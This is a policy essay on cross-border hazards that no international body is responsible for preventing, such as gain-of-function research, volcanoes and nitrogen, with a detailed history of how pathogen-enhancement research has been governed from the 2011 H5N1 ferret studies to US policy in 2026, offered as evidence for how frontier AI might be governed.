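# International hazards that no institution owned, and what they predict for frontier AI

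## What it means for a hazard to have no international owner

Many hazards cross national borders, and states usually deal with them through treaties and international organisations. The World Health Organization (WHO) helps governments detect and contain epidemics, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 states phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But for some hazards, no international body had a clear responsibility for prevention. This was true of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, ocean fertilisation (adding nutrients such as iron to the sea so that plankton take up carbon dioxide), solar geoengineering (reflecting some sunlight back to space to cool the Earth), space debris, the resistance of microbes to drugs, and harm to marine life on the high seas. Governments later negotiated new rules for some of these hazards, but have produced at most voluntary guidelines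 for others. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same problem today, and the older cases may offer evidence of how states might handle it.

"Orphan risk" is a convenient name for a hazard that crosses borders and that no international body is clearly responsible for preventing. The term is not established, and scholars of global governance write of "gaps" and "ungoverned" activities instead. A similar term is used in the management of computer systems. Open Measure's dictionary entry *Orphan System* defines an orphan as a system without an owner and adds that, with nobody responsible, nothing assures that the system will meet its requirements. The metaphor misleads in one respect, because international ownership is usually partial.

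### How a body gets its responsibilities

States give an international body most of its tasks. Such a task, together with the powers that go with it, is called a mandate. For the UN, the Secretary-General's *Mandate implementation review* (2025) defines a mandate as a request or directive for action in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of a UN body made up of governments. An organisation such as the WHO also has a founding treaty that lists its functions.

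Either way, governments make the choice. The UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026) restates the principle that decisions on mandates are the "exclusive prerogative of Member States". Under the resolution, a mandate stays valid until the UN has carried it out or it expires, unless states decide to change, merge or retire it. An organisation's staff can report a new danger they notice, but they cannot give themselves a mandate to deal with it.

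A dispute over nuclear weapons tested the limits of an international body's mandate. In 1993 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. According to the United Nations' summary of the ruling, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the judges accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures to protect people in case someone uses them. But that work would be the same whether or not the weapons were legal, and none of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution mentions legality. Unlike states, which have a general competence, international organisations have only the powers that their founders gave them for a particular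 purpose, which the Court called the "principle of speciality". They also have implied powers where these are necessary to meet their objectives, but the Court did not think the WHO needed the power to address the legality of nuclear weapons.

Judge Weeramantry dissented, arguing that planning and prevention are part of any health authority's work and that the WHO needed the legal answer for that purpose. The argument has some force, and similar ones arise for other new hazards, since almost all of them touch health, weather or the sea and so give some existing body a reason to take an interest. In the majority's view, however, having an interest in a hazard does not give a body a mandate to deal with it.

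To extend a mandate, then, the member states have to decide to do so, and how they decide varies. Almost all international organisations have formal voting rules in their charters, as Lockwood Payton (2010) notes, yet many often decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes only if no member objects. The UN climate talks are an extreme case. Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* explains that their Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting at which a treaty's members take decisions, always works by consensus, without even the last-resort majority vote that most other environmental conventions allow. According to the news site Grist, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected in 1991 to a clause that would have permitted a two-thirds vote once efforts at consensus had failed, and the members have never agreed on a voting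 rule. Kemp (2014) argued that this in effect gives every party a veto.

When a body decides by consensus, one determined state can stop it from taking on a new hazard. A voting rule weakens the objector's position but does not remove it, because a treaty amendment ordinarily binds only the states that accept it. There is also no standard way to amend a treaty. In *Treaty amendment procedures*, Bélanger and Morin surveyed 491 procedures across 691 environmental agreements and had to build a typology to sort them.

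### Binding treaties, soft law and entry into force

The kind of text states have agreed to also matters a good deal. A treaty binds the states that ratify it (formally accept it as law). Members of the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, for instance, have a legal duty to control activities under their jurisdiction that are found likely to do harm by altering the ozone layer.

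Soft law consists of guidelines, declarations and decisions that states agree to without taking on a legal duty. In 2010 the Conference of the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited its members to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. *Solar Geoengineering Governance* (Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta, 2025) describes the decision as not directly binding, but still gives it some weight because all the members agreed to it and it interprets a treaty that does bind them.

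Even a treaty binds no state as soon as diplomats adopt it. It must first enter into force, which usually happens once a set number of states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol took less than sixteen months, while the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules for how treaties work, took from May 1969 to January 1980. A state that never ratifies a treaty does not become a party to it. The United States, for example, signed the Convention on Biological Diversity but has not ratified it.

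### Four ways to lack an owner

"No owner" can describe at least four different situations.

In the simplest case, no institution covers the hazard at all, as with very large volcanic eruptions. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) estimate in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* that a super-volcanic eruption happens about once in 17,000 years, far more often than a globally catastrophic asteroid impact. Yet no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk, and there is no standard international system of alert levels. Existing efforts consist mostly of cooperation among observatories and research institutes, which share data and try to improve monitoring.

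For other hazards, several bodies each cover part of the problem. Nitrogen pollution is a rather extreme example. The UN climate convention covers nitrous oxide, a convention on long-range air pollution covers nitrogen oxides and ammonia, and a European water convention covers nitrates and nitrites. The CBD had a target for excess nutrients, and separate commissions look after the Baltic and the north-east Atlantic. No agreement covers nitrogen as a whole, and Rhodes and Kemp think this fragmentation has hindered efforts to control it. Academics call this kind of arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one issue, with none in charge of the others.

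The way the UN issues mandates makes this outcome likely. More than 20 intergovernmental UN bodies issue them, and the UN Secretary-General found that these bodies may work in relative isolation, without full knowledge of one another's programmes. Since 1990, an average of 20 subjects a year have appeared both in General Assembly resolutions and in those of the Economic and Social Council or the Human Rights Council. Even with this much duplication, a subject can easily be left to nobody, because few people can see the whole system. To improve matters, states agreed in the resolution of March 2026 that anyone who proposes a new mandate must supply a short note on existing mandates in the field, the likely cost, and which part of the UN system would take the lead.

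A third possibility is that one body clearly covers the subject but can only study it and give advice. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has the expertise and the legal mandate to assess how changes in weather and climate affect human life. But as Ruddigkeit and colleagues point out, states have given it no regulatory power. If someone deliberately tried to change the weather, the WMO could assess the consequences but not forbid the attempt.

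Finally, rules may cover the use of a technology but not its development. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but a state could develop and stockpile them without breaking it. States banned the development, production and possession of biological weapons only with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975. A rule on use does little about dangers that arise earlier, such as an accident in a laboratory whose staff meant no harm.

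Actual hazards tend to mix these situations, with an adviser for one part, a treaty on use for another and nothing for the rest.

### Gaps and deficits

People who call a hazard "ungoverned" may mean that no rule exists, or that the rules do not work. Ruddigkeit and colleagues distinguish a gap, where no regulation, norm or institution covers a given impact, from a deficit, where an arrangement applies but is weak because important states have not joined, the members cannot reach decisions, or nobody can enforce them. They drew this distinction for solar geoengineering, where they think other scholars have overstated the gaps, but it is useful well beyond that subject.

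The distinction between a gap and a deficit matters because the remedies differ. To fill a gap, somebody has to draft a mandate and persuade states to adopt it. With a deficit, the mandate already exists but political will, money or enforcement is missing. The UN Environment Programme, for example, is responsible for coordinating the UN's environmental agreements. Rhodes and Kemp judge that it has often struggled to do so because it has too few resources, and a further resolution telling it to coordinate would change nothing. *Conclusion*, an essay by the Global Challenges Foundation, which funds work on catastrophic risk, similarly argues that gridlock, weak enforcement and chronic underfunding hold back institutions from the Security Council to the environmental treaties.

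States can also turn a gap into a deficit by assigning a hazard to an institution without adequate funding. In 2024 more than 15 per cent of General Assembly resolutions called for new activities "within existing resources", which gives each activity a nominal owner but no new money. The UN Secretary-General reports that such resolutions are over four times as common as they were in 2000.

The line between a gap and a deficit is less firm than the definitions suggest because it depends on what one counts. Ruddigkeit and colleagues count impacts. If one treaty covers damage to the ozone layer and another covers damage to biodiversity, an activity that might cause both is, to that extent, covered. Rhodes and Kemp look for rules about the activity itself. The two approaches can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same treaties. A body that may only advise is hard to classify under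 either approach. It looks like a deficit because the body exists, but fixing it requires new powers that only a new mandate can supply.

For orphan risks, it seems better to start by asking who governs the activity that causes the hazard. A hazard's effects nearly always fall within some institution's remit, but that alone doesn't make anyone responsible for preventing the cause. Ruddigkeit and colleagues acknowledge this in their own case, finding that no existing body could by itself assess all the impacts or govern the activity as a whole.

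### A map of the ungoverned hazards

The verdicts on volcanoes and nitrogen come from a much wider survey, which the Global Challenges Foundation commissioned from two researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It first appeared as Kemp and Rhodes (2019) and reappeared in 2024 as an anthology chapter that still describes the situation as of 2019.

The survey covers global catastrophic risks, which the two researchers define as risks that could plausibly kill a tenth or more of humanity. They examined eight hazards: AI, asteroid impact, pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare, climate change, solar geoengineering, nuclear war, super-volcanic eruptions, and risks not yet known. They also included two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse. For each hazard, and for ecological collapse, they drew a diagram of the regime complex. Each diagram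 has treaties and intergovernmental organisations at its core, and includes expert networks, campaign groups or bilateral agreements where much of the governance depends on them. They then listed what the arrangements covered, what was missing and what needed attention, and graded the gaps by size. The diagrams are meant to be representative, not exhaustive, and the grades are expert judgements.

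They found dense governance for nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, and biological and chemical weapons, though they often doubted that it worked. In Ruddigkeit and colleagues' terms, these problems are largely deficits. For catastrophic uses of AI, solar geoengineering, super-volcanic eruptions, unknown risks, inequality and much of ecological collapse, they found more gaps than effective policy. They also put asteroid impacts in this group, which is a little odd because they rated asteroid monitoring as reasonably good. No central body had the power to coordinate responses to such risks or the job of foreseeing them.

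Rhodes and Kemp singled out three AI dangers: cyberwarfare that uses AI, lethal autonomous weapons, and the misalignment or misuse of "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant a general system roughly equal to a human in cognitive ability. Autonomous weapons could potentially be regulated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that states can extend by adding protocols, although the great powers showed little interest in doing so. High-level machine intelligence had no equivalent, and Rhodes and Kemp called its development "ungoverned" and the most neglected area of international AI law. Companies' self-governance and the efforts of expert communities only partly filled the gap. A 2017 survey they cite counted 45 projects to build such systems, in 30 countries, and only 15 of the projects were directly involved in safety research. The International Telecommunication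 Union held yearly AI summits but could regulate only telecommunications. The International Organization for Standardization had set up a committee on AI standards but had no mandate over these dangers.

Officials at the time were not much more confident. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology, including civil servants at the UN, the European Commission and the UK government, mostly between late 2019 and 2020, around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Many were sceptical of existing arrangements, and several thought that better ones would come only after a disaster. One interviewee who had written AI policy was unsure what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, so this is only a sample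 of informed opinion, but it agrees with the map.

The map has limits as a guide to orphan risks. Its eight hazards do not include space debris or ocean fertilisation, and it mentions antimicrobial resistance only in passing. More importantly, it is a snapshot, so it can show where a gap is but not how long the gap had existed or why earlier attempts to close it had failed. Explaining those things requires following each hazard over time and asking the same questions about every case: which treaties and agencies covered it, which part each of them covered, what fell outside, who tried to fill the gap, who resisted, and what came of the attempt and when.

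## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous: the WHO, the Biological Weapons Convention and the bird flu experiments of 2011

Virologists sometimes alter a virus to learn what would make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. This is called gain-of-function research, though the term strictly covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that the term became common in policy debates in 2011 because of two studies of bird flu, and that US policies have since used it only for research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

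If such a virus escaped, or someone released it on purpose, the epidemic could reach any country. The international rules closest to this problem are the BWC's rules on weapons and the WHO's rules on disease.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Under Article I of the BWC, each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A second clause bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The drafters attached no list of forbidden microbes, so the ban also applies to viruses that nobody had discovered or made in 1972. Rhodes and Kemp note that members have repeatedly confirmed that the ban covers all relevant advances in science.

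The drawback is that legality depends on purpose. A scientist who makes an influenza virus more transmissible in order to improve vaccines has a peaceful aim, so the experiment is lawful however dangerous the virus. The reference to quantities doesn't help much. A government would struggle to justify a tonne of anthrax spores, but a contagious virus copies itself, so even the small amount in a research laboratory could start an epidemic.

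Article IV requires each member to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. It lets governments choose the measures and does not oblige them to supervise risky work with peaceful aims. The US National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), an account of an international workshop, reported that only a limited number of countries explicitly regulated "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could also use to do harm. More often, governments relied on controls over particular pathogens, genetically modified organisms or exports.

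Members could widen the treaty, but an amendment takes effect only once a majority have accepted it, according to the summary of the articles on the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. A wider ban might also be hard to reconcile with Article X, which requires members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of materials and information for peaceful purposes.

The BWC has no system for checking compliance. A member that suspects another can consult it under Article V, or complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation. Negotiations on a verification system failed in the early 2000s. This September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is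 Working to Keep Up* (2026) described talks in which compliance was still one of the subjects.

Members of the convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year. They report on their research centres and laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories, among other things. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's background document on the convention (2025) puts the highest number of reports in any one year at 113, from a membership of 189. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so even complete and honest reports would arrive too late to inform a decision about a planned experiment.

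The treaty also has no organisation to run it, and its text does not provide for one, as UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007) noted when the support unit opened with three officers. The unit services meetings, handles the yearly reports and encourages more states to join. In 2022 the members agreed to enlarge it to four staff, although the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers and an intern. One introduction to the *Biological Weapons Convention*, with membership figures from September 2024, puts the treaty's annual budget at just over $2.1 million.

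Chemical weapons have their own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which had around 500 staff in 2019, according to Rhodes and Kemp. Its members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, about forty times the BWC's, and 210 industry inspections (OPCW, 2025). A BWC agency of that size would make it harder to cheat on the treaty. But it would do little about gain-of-function research, because its inspectors would be looking for hostile purposes and would pass a peaceful experiment.

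### The World Health Organization

The WHO's constitution makes it the directing and coordinating authority on international health work. Its functions include promoting health research and helping to eradicate epidemic diseases, but none expressly covers licensing experiments or inspecting laboratories. After the ruling on nuclear weapons, the WHO would struggle to derive such powers from a general interest in health.

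The WHO's member states could create binding rules. Article 21 of the WHO constitution allows the World Health Assembly to adopt regulations on quarantine and other procedures meant to prevent the international spread of disease. These regulations bind every member that does not opt out within a set period, so states need not ratify them separately. A rule on laboratories that handle potential pandemic viruses might plausibly qualify. States have instead used the power for the International Health Regulations, whose 2005 version took effect in 2007.

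The regulations mostly concern detecting and responding to outbreaks. Each state must maintain the capacity to do both, and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international health emergency. This duty applies whatever the origin of the disease, so it would cover an outbreak that began in a laboratory. But it starts only when there is an event to report, so no state has to tell the WHO about a dangerous experiment beforehand or ask for its approval.

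The WHO gives advice on laboratory safety. Its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, which dates from 1983 and is now in its fourth edition, sets out good practice that governments are free to adopt or ignore. The WHO's early work on dual-use research was not binding either. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) lists a WHO paper in 2005, a workshop in 2006 and a guidance document in 2010 that laboratories could use to assess their own oversight.

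Smallpox is an exception. After vaccination eradicated the disease, states agreed to keep the remaining virus in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams inspect both every two years, and a WHO committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus. An international body can evidently supervise dangerous research when states want it to, although it surely helped that only two governments held the virus.

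### Accidents in lawful research

In 2004 researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS at work. The infection spread outside the laboratory, and nine people fell ill in all, one of whom died. No one had intended any harm, so the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was irrelevant. The WHO could help once people were sick, but it had no authority over how the institute stored or handled the virus. The IPPC, the international treaty on plant health, describes the BWC as the main regime for deliberate disease, complementing other efforts on natural and accidental disease. For accidents, those other efforts were voluntary guidance beforehand and an emergency response afterwards.

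Scientists, their employers, their funders and, in some countries, a national regulator likewise decided whether an experiment should take place at all. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that no single international institution had "the mandate or capacity" to oversee dual-use research of concern, the small part of dual-use research that could do serious harm. No institution was giving the subject systematic attention either. This is a coverage gap and not merely a deficit, because even a perfectly enforced BWC would not cover peaceful but dangerous experiments.

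### The bird flu experiments of 2011

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60 per cent of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Virologists disagreed about whether it could ever do so easily. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested the possibility in ferrets, which respond to influenza much as humans do. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam showed that an H5N1 virus could gain the ability to spread between ferrets through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison showed the same for a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu strain. The ferrets that caught these viruses through the air did not die, which early press coverage largely overlooked.

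The NIH had chosen to fund the work, and the two institutions and their national authorities were responsible for its safety. No international body had any say. A public dispute began only after the teams had finished and submitted their papers, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

The US government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish them only if certain details of the methods were removed. It also wanted a way to give those details to researchers with a legitimate need. The recommendations were not binding, and Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, told the board on legal advice that it had no authority to redact manuscripts.

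The US government also had limited power to restrict such research. According to the National Academies, it can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, with narrow exceptions for nuclear weapons and patent applications. Since 1985 its policy has also been to leave basic research unrestricted unless national security requires classification.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days so that governments and others could discuss it. The pause was voluntary, and a laboratory that ignored it would have broken no law. It ended up lasting about a year.

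The WHO held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The organization had no power over research or publication, but it had standing because of its role in preparing for influenza pandemics. In 2011 its members had adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share flu viruses and expect information and other benefits, such as vaccines, in return. Indonesia and others had complained that they gained too little from cooperating, so a decision to keep results from them could have threatened the arrangement. The WHO called the meeting a technical consultation, meaning that experts give an opinion and states take on no obligations.

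The 22 participants favoured publishing the papers in full, after a delay, and extending the pause. They concluded that redaction would not work, because knowledgeable scientists could easily guess what was missing and no one had a practical way to send the details to the right people around the world while keeping them secret. To build such a system, governments would first have to agree on security, access and liability. The lack of an international institution thus became an argument for publication. Some critics thought the result was a foregone conclusion because so many of the participants were influenza virologists.

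The American board met again on 29 and 30 March. It now had revised versions of the papers and more information about the experiments, and the government still could not compel anyone to withhold the details. This time the board recommended publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. At the same time, the US government announced a policy on dual-use research of concern, which covered seven types of experiment with any of 15 agents and toxins, but only where federal money was involved. In April the government removed from the board's charter the task of reviewing specific experiments of a new or especially difficult kind.

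Only the Dutch government used a binding legal power. It insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science* in the United States, citing European Union rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Those rules draw on the control lists of the Australia Group, an informal association of some 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. The rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that the exemption covered his paper. But he applied for the licence, and the government granted it in late April.

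Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeals court set the judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether the exemption applied. It seems odd that the strongest power anyone used was a law against the spread of weapons, applied to a public health paper. The law also could not prevent an accident, since the virus already existed.

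*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The editors made the final decision in each case. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over, except in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the work. The following month, the US Department of Health and Human Services began special reviews of funding requests for such H5N1 experiments, and American policy changed again from 2014. These rules could apply to a laboratory in Rotterdam only because it took American money.

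### The dispute over risks and benefits

Viruses mutate constantly, so supporters of gain-of-function research think it is better to find out which mutations are dangerous before they arise in nature. If those mutations turn up in viruses from birds, officials can judge the threat sooner and decide which vaccines to prepare and stockpile. Some scientists also hope the work will lead to drugs that are effective against whole families of viruses. The ferret experiments established that H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between mammals, which some virologists had doubted.

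Critics answer that such knowledge has not led to vaccines or drugs, and that researchers might learn as much from computer modelling. They favour work on universal vaccines and faster vaccine production, which would help against a new virus whatever its mutations. Some add that experiments on potential pandemic pathogens are ethical only if no safer method could bring the same benefit to public health. This test is hard to meet, because researchers can seldom prove in advance that every alternative would fail.

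The critics' main worry has also changed. In 2011 they feared that someone might use the published methods to make a weapon. According to the National Academies, attention moved towards accidents after a series of safety lapses at US federal laboratories in 2014. Controlling publication might hinder a terrorist, but it does nothing to stop a leak. To prevent leaks, someone has to oversee the laboratory or forbid the experiment.

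In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance of a laboratory leak that causes a pandemic. From records of infections in American high-containment laboratories, they estimated a chance of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year that a worker becomes infected. They put the chance that one such infection leads to a pandemic at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of a pandemic of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year. Using assumptions about how many people a pandemic would kill, they calculated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that a laboratory does such work.

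Fouchier objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that averages from other laboratories, working with other pathogens, were a poor guide to the risk at a purpose-built facility with extra containment and vaccinated staff. His figures implied that an infection which then spread to others would occur less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby found this impossible to believe, given that the universe is about 14 billion years old. Their argument seems stronger, since such a low figure leaves almost no room for unforeseen mistakes. But their own estimate rests on just a handful of recorded infections, and the wide range for the second step shows how little anyone knows about what would follow an infection.

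Better data would narrow the disagreement, but the Congressional Research Service found that even the United States has no single repository for reports of laboratory incidents. Institutions have to report some incidents to federal agencies, depending on the pathogen and the source of funding, while others never become known outside the institution. Some researchers conclude that no assessment can reliably show whether the benefits exceed the risks. Others reply that people in many fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data. Neither side can test its assumptions against worldwide accident records, partly because no international body is responsible for collecting them from laboratories.

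## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous: national rules and the search for an international one

With no international body in charge, US grant conditions have affected this research more than any treaty has. The United States spends more public money on biomedical research than any other country and funds some of it abroad, so its conditions can apply to laboratories in other countries. It has rewritten those conditions several times since the bird flu dispute.

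### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014, after the safety lapses at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better able to spread through the air between mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants, or who used private money, to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects, and the NIH later let roughly half of them continue.

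The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review framework. Before the NIH could fund work likely to create or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", it had to send the proposal to a departmental panel. The term meant a pathogen made more transmissible or more virulent, and likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. The framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The NIH decided which proposals met the definition, and in the first five years only a handful reached the panel. Because the panel worked in private, outsiders could not easily tell whether there was very little research of this kind or the NIH read the definition narrowly.

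Covid-19 and concern about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan prompted the next revision, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (*Science*, 2024). The May 2024 policy put dual-use research and research on enhanced pandemic pathogens under one set of rules. It sent more experiments to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. Both sides of the old argument received it fairly well. In the *New York Times*, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, the critic who had tried to estimate the risk of a leak, gave it an A minus but complained about secrecy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, was broadly positive but thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

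Laboratories had a year to prepare for the policy, but on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or those with poor oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until the new rules were ready. The science office also had to produce a strategy for research done without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered.

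The NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that the government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The replacement policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

### What the United States now refuses to fund

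In its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) gave up the earlier lists of pathogens. The new definition can apply to any biological agent, including one that harms only crops or livestock. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life;
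2. disrupting a useful immune response, or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other useful treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. generating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

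The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled epidemic or large losses to farming. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions. The ferret experiments of 2011 would presumably not get American federal funding today.

The ban leaves officials some discretion. Under a footnote, they should weigh the benefit of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers projects that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Agencies may fund these after a review to make sure that they do not fall under the ban. Much depends on how reviewers distinguish a substantial risk from a mere possibility.

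The policy assigns those reviews to a single new body for the whole government, replacing separate reviews by the funding agencies. Scientists and their institutions first assess their own proposals and attest to the result. The new body then examines the "potential" cases, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that applicants declared to need no review. A laboratory that makes a false declaration can lose its grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The funding agencies set up the body, officials sit on it alongside scientists, and it only makes recommendations, although the government calls it independent. It must report publicly every year, which answers part of Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 rules.

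The rules are stricter for research abroad. Agencies may not fund any life-science research, however harmless, in a "country of concern" or with an institution or individual of concern elsewhere outside the United States. For risky research in other countries with weak oversight, officials must first judge the threat and the laboratory's ability to manage it.

The policy encourages other countries to end such research, but foreign laboratories that take no American money can ignore its rules. The government also acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop dangerous research at every American organisation. Universities and companies that receive federal life-science funds must report privately financed work of this kind each year, while those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. Purely computational research, including the design of new agents, is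 still allowed unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but the ban applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose only to convene a group of agencies to watch developments where AI and biology meet.

ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a single, clear standard in its summary of the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Many of the people who must apply it disagree. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, objected that the broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted investment in safe facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,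 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 rules, thought the new ones were meant to have a chilling effect. Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, told reporters that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", in an article that SEJ excerpted as *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

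Guidance from the agencies may settle some of this. They have 90 days from the policy's release to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). In the meantime, projects that NIH had already flagged stay on hold (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

Canada, by contrast, regulates possession of the pathogen. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since 2015, a laboratory generally needs a federal licence to work with microbes that cause human disease, and breaking the law is a crime. The Act applies to privately funded work, which the American policy leaves out, although the licence covers a laboratory's activities in general and not each experiment. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 sorts biotechnology research into three levels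 of risk and requires organisations to obtain approval or register before doing work in the upper two. A virologist could thus face a criminal statute in one country, a funding condition in another and very little regulation in a third, and none of these governments has to tell the others what it has allowed.

### The WHO after Covid-19

The WHO has tried to align national practices through advice. In September 2022 it published a global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, which covers laboratory accidents, theft and deliberate release, and dual-use research together. The framework sets out tasks for governments, funders, universities, publishers and scientists, and includes tools such as checklists and case studies. It is voluntary, but it fills a gap in the older guidance, which had largely left laboratories to assess themselves.

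In 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted its first major resolution on laboratory biological risk since 2005. It urges states to strengthen their national rules and oversight and asks the WHO to help them. The resolution is again soft law, and it leaves each government to decide which experiments are too dangerous.

States considered a binding rule in the Pandemic Agreement negotiations, which began after Covid-19. A February 2023 draft would have required countries to apply international standards to laboratories that genetically alter organisms to make them more transmissible and more harmful, and to oversee and report on those laboratories. That description is close to a definition of gain-of-function research. The text that the Assembly adopted in May 2025 omits the specific reference and keeps a more general duty to work on preventing accidental exposure, misuse and release from laboratories,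 within each country's own laws and capacities. Under another article, nothing in the agreement lets WHO staff dictate national laws or policies.

Even this weaker duty does not yet bind anyone. States cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex on sharing pathogens, and the agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. According to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), negotiators hope to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2027. The annex would set up a system for quickly sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for access to vaccines, tests and treatments. Indonesia wanted much the same bargain over influenza before 2011. Negotiators have spent far more time on the sharing system than on the safety of the laboratories that would receive the samples.

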